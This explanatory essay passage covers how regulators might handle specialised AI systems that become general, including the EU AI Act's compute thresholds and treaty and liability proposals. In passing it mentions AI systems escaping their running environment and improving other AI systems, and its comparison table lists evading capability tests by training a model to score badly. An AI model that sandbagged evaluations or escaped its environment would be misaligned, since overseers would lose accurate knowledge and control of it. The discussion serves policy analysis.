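A company will tend to underestimate the harm from failing to notice that a system is becoming general if other people would bear most of that harm. This is one reason for governments to set their own thresholds.

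### How the EU draws the line

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and by its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but gives no specific test for either. The European Commission therefore uses two simpler signs in its 2025 guidelines. A model will normally count as general-purpose if:

- its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications), and
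- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

Developers can estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of weights by the number of pieces of training data, then by six. A model with 1 billion weights and 15 trillion pieces of text needs about 9 × 10^22 operations, just below the threshold. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

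There are exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can only do a narrow set of tasks, and one that doesn't meet it is general-purpose if it is unusually broad. The guidelines illustrate this with models trained using 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold:

| Model | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of internet text | Yes | Probably |
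| Plays chess or video games | No, if it generates no language, images or video from text | No |
| Models the weather | No, for the same reason | No |
| Transcribes speech | Yes, because it generates text | No, if transcription is all it does well |
| Generates sound effects and some incoherent speech | Yes, because it generates speech | No, if it does only a narrow set of tasks well |

The chess and weather models fail the criterion, and their narrow range of tasks confirms the result. The transcription model is outside the rules only because of the exception. If a later checkpoint began to answer the questions it heard instead of transcribing them, its developer would find it harder to rely on that exception. Testing the model during training would help show when this changed.

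The criterion suits language models better than specialised systems that might be becoming general. Evo 2 learned rules that have nothing to do with biology, but it outputs only DNA. By the usual estimate, its largest version took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train, so it easily passes the compute threshold and fails the criterion only because of its output. An exceptionally general genome model would still fall under the Act, but the guidelines don't specify how general it would have to be or how to test for that.

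Capability scores, such as those Burden and colleagues proposed, are one alternative. The Commission says it may consider benchmarks in future, and the Joint Research Centre (2025) has published a set of outside studies to inform that work.

#### Narrowed models

A developer who narrows a general model usually doesn't become the provider of a new one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose the hospital starts with a model that has 8 billion weights and took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train. Fine-tuning it on 50 million pieces of text takes about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the one-third threshold.

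This spares the hospital a lot of paperwork, and the original provider keeps its own duties. But compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model, because a single demonstration can bring out a hidden ability.

#### The position in 2026

The European Commission does not appear to have revised the 10^23 criterion in 2026. The web page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed no new version in May. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the subject to 18 July 2026, but the published document is dated 18 July 2025, so the year is probably a mistake. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act delayed many rules for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule.

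There has been more pressure to change a different threshold. The Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, which brings extra testing and security duties. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments wanted this threshold updated because tens of models would soon pass it, but that the Commission had not committed to an update. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

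The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

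The consequences of crossing the EU's line are fairly modest for a specialised system that becomes an ordinary general-purpose model. The system does not become illegal, but its provider has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy.

### Proposals to restrict general systems

Some people want much stricter limits on general systems, with exceptions for specialised ones. Their proposals all have to cover systems that start out specialised but may become general.

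*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a 20-year ban on building superintelligence. It uses computing power as a rough measure of general intelligence, and national regulators would license large training runs. It would also ban particular abilities, such as improving other AI systems or escaping the environment in which a system runs. Developers would have to justify in advance their belief that a system lacks these abilities.

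One objection is that nobody can prove that a large model lacks an ability. Supporters could reply that developers shouldn't run systems whose limits they can't explain. The requirement is much easier to meet for some specialised systems. A small network that returns one temperature cannot write software that improves other AI systems, and its developer can show this without testing thousands of tasks. The developer of a large genome model would find this harder to show.

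#### Liability and caps on computation

Aguirre would also measure the computation used to train and run AI systems. Developers would report it in a standard form, and there would be hard caps on both training and operation. Governments could enforce the caps through the law and through security features in AI chips, which only a handful of companies make.

He would add strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Developers of these systems would have to pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. More limited systems would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from that liability. Regulators would also match their oversight to the risk, first nationally and later internationally.

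Aguirre argues that restricting general systems would not mean giving up most of the benefits of AI, because powerful tools can provide many of them, including in medicine and science, while people stay in control. AlphaFold is some evidence for this, but it is much less clear whether specialised tools could replace general systems across the whole economy.

The safe harbour also gives developers a reason not to look for side capabilities, because a developer that finds one might lose the protection. One solution would be to protect only developers that run an agreed set of tests and report the results.

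Aguirre hopes that people will build sophisticated systems from several tools while keeping human oversight, but each tool might qualify for the safe harbour even if the combined system is general.

#### A treaty based on computing power

The most detailed enforcement plan of the three comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that set these limits on training:

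| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing AI chips through supply-chain records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then monitor how people used the chips. Outside a monitored facility, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, 16 chips would take roughly four years to reach 10^24 operations, but about two weeks to reach 10^22. The limit would make secret training on a prohibited scale very slow, but it wouldn't prevent unapproved runs in the middle band.

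Scher and colleagues want explicit exceptions for safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. But their main limits are on the number of operations, whatever the system is for. If the genome company trains its 2 billion weights on a trillion DNA letters, it will use about 1.2 × 10^22 operations and need approval. Training the largest Evo 2 again would break the ban unless an exception covered it. The coalition would still need capability tests to judge whether a system is specialised and likely to stay that way before granting an exception.

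Scher and colleagues respond to several objections, including that governments could wait and stop development later, when the danger is clearer. They reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. This argument has some force because abilities can be hidden or appear suddenly. It supports leaving a wide safety margin, but doesn't show that the limit should be 10^24 operations rather than ten times more or less.

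Many people would also object to restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues accept that these are normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in about four years, and could escape monitoring. A new approach to AI might lower the requirement much faster. This is a strong argument that a fixed limit on compute can't work for long by itself. But restricting research makes the proposal much more intrusive than one would expect from its table of limits, since the coalition would interview researchers and watch for work on forbidden methods.

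Tracking chips and researchers might help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that an unregulated race is more dangerous in this respect, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect. To someone who doubts that, the surveillance does definite harm for a speculative benefit.

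Scher and colleagues also admit that there isn't enough political will to adopt the agreement now, and propose reaching it in stages. Their case depends heavily on how bad a miss would be. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement. The same reasoning led to pausing after a clean test, but the possible loss here is far greater.

### Limits on compute, capability and use

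Regulators can also limit what people use a system for. The AI Act does this for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit. A company could likewise license its genome model only for research on bacteria.

Compute limits, capability tests and limits on use make different mistakes:

| | Compute limits | Capability tests | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for a developer's own count, high for outside inspection | High, because unusual systems need their own tests | Low to write, higher to enforce |
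| Ways to evade them | Under-report training, or use more efficient methods | Train the model to score badly, or test it carelessly | Ignore the terms, or use copied weights |
| Harmless systems they catch | Large chess, weather and genome models | Narrow systems that pass through a shortcut | Safe work in a restricted field |
| Risky systems they miss | Small models with broad abilities | Systems with abilities that nobody tested | Systems with dangerous abilities and an approved purpose |

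Compute is the easiest of these to measure before a system exists, and a compute threshold greatly reduces the number of systems to examine. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be. A regulator could examine a few hundred models, but not every model ever trained.

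However, where to draw the line is partly a matter of judgement. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines set it at 10^22 operations. The final version raised it to 10^23. The Commission explained that the smaller models in its draft were research projects from non-commercial groups, which it didn't consider representative. A fixed line also becomes less accurate over time, because a growing number of ordinary models exceed it as companies spend more on training, and better methods allow more models below it to be capable.

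Capability tests come closer to measuring what regulators want to know, but they depend on the people who run them. A careless developer can miss an ability without lying. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. For specialised systems, the EU would need to hire people who can write tests using DNA sequences or chess positions.

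Limits on use work best while the developer runs the system on its own computers, because the developer can then watch requests and cut people off. Once the developer has published the weights, it has little control over what anyone does with them. Limits on use also leave the system's abilities unchanged.

For specialised systems, it would probably work best to use compute to decide which developers have to test, and the test results to decide how to treat each system. A large chess network that passes a well-designed suite could continue without special restrictions, but its developer would have to test it again after any major change. The compute rule would not cover smaller systems, so regulators would also need the power to ask for tests when they have another reason for concern, such as a surprising result from an outside researcher. Limits on use could deal with abilities that are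 acceptable for some users but not for others, provided the developer keeps control of the weights.
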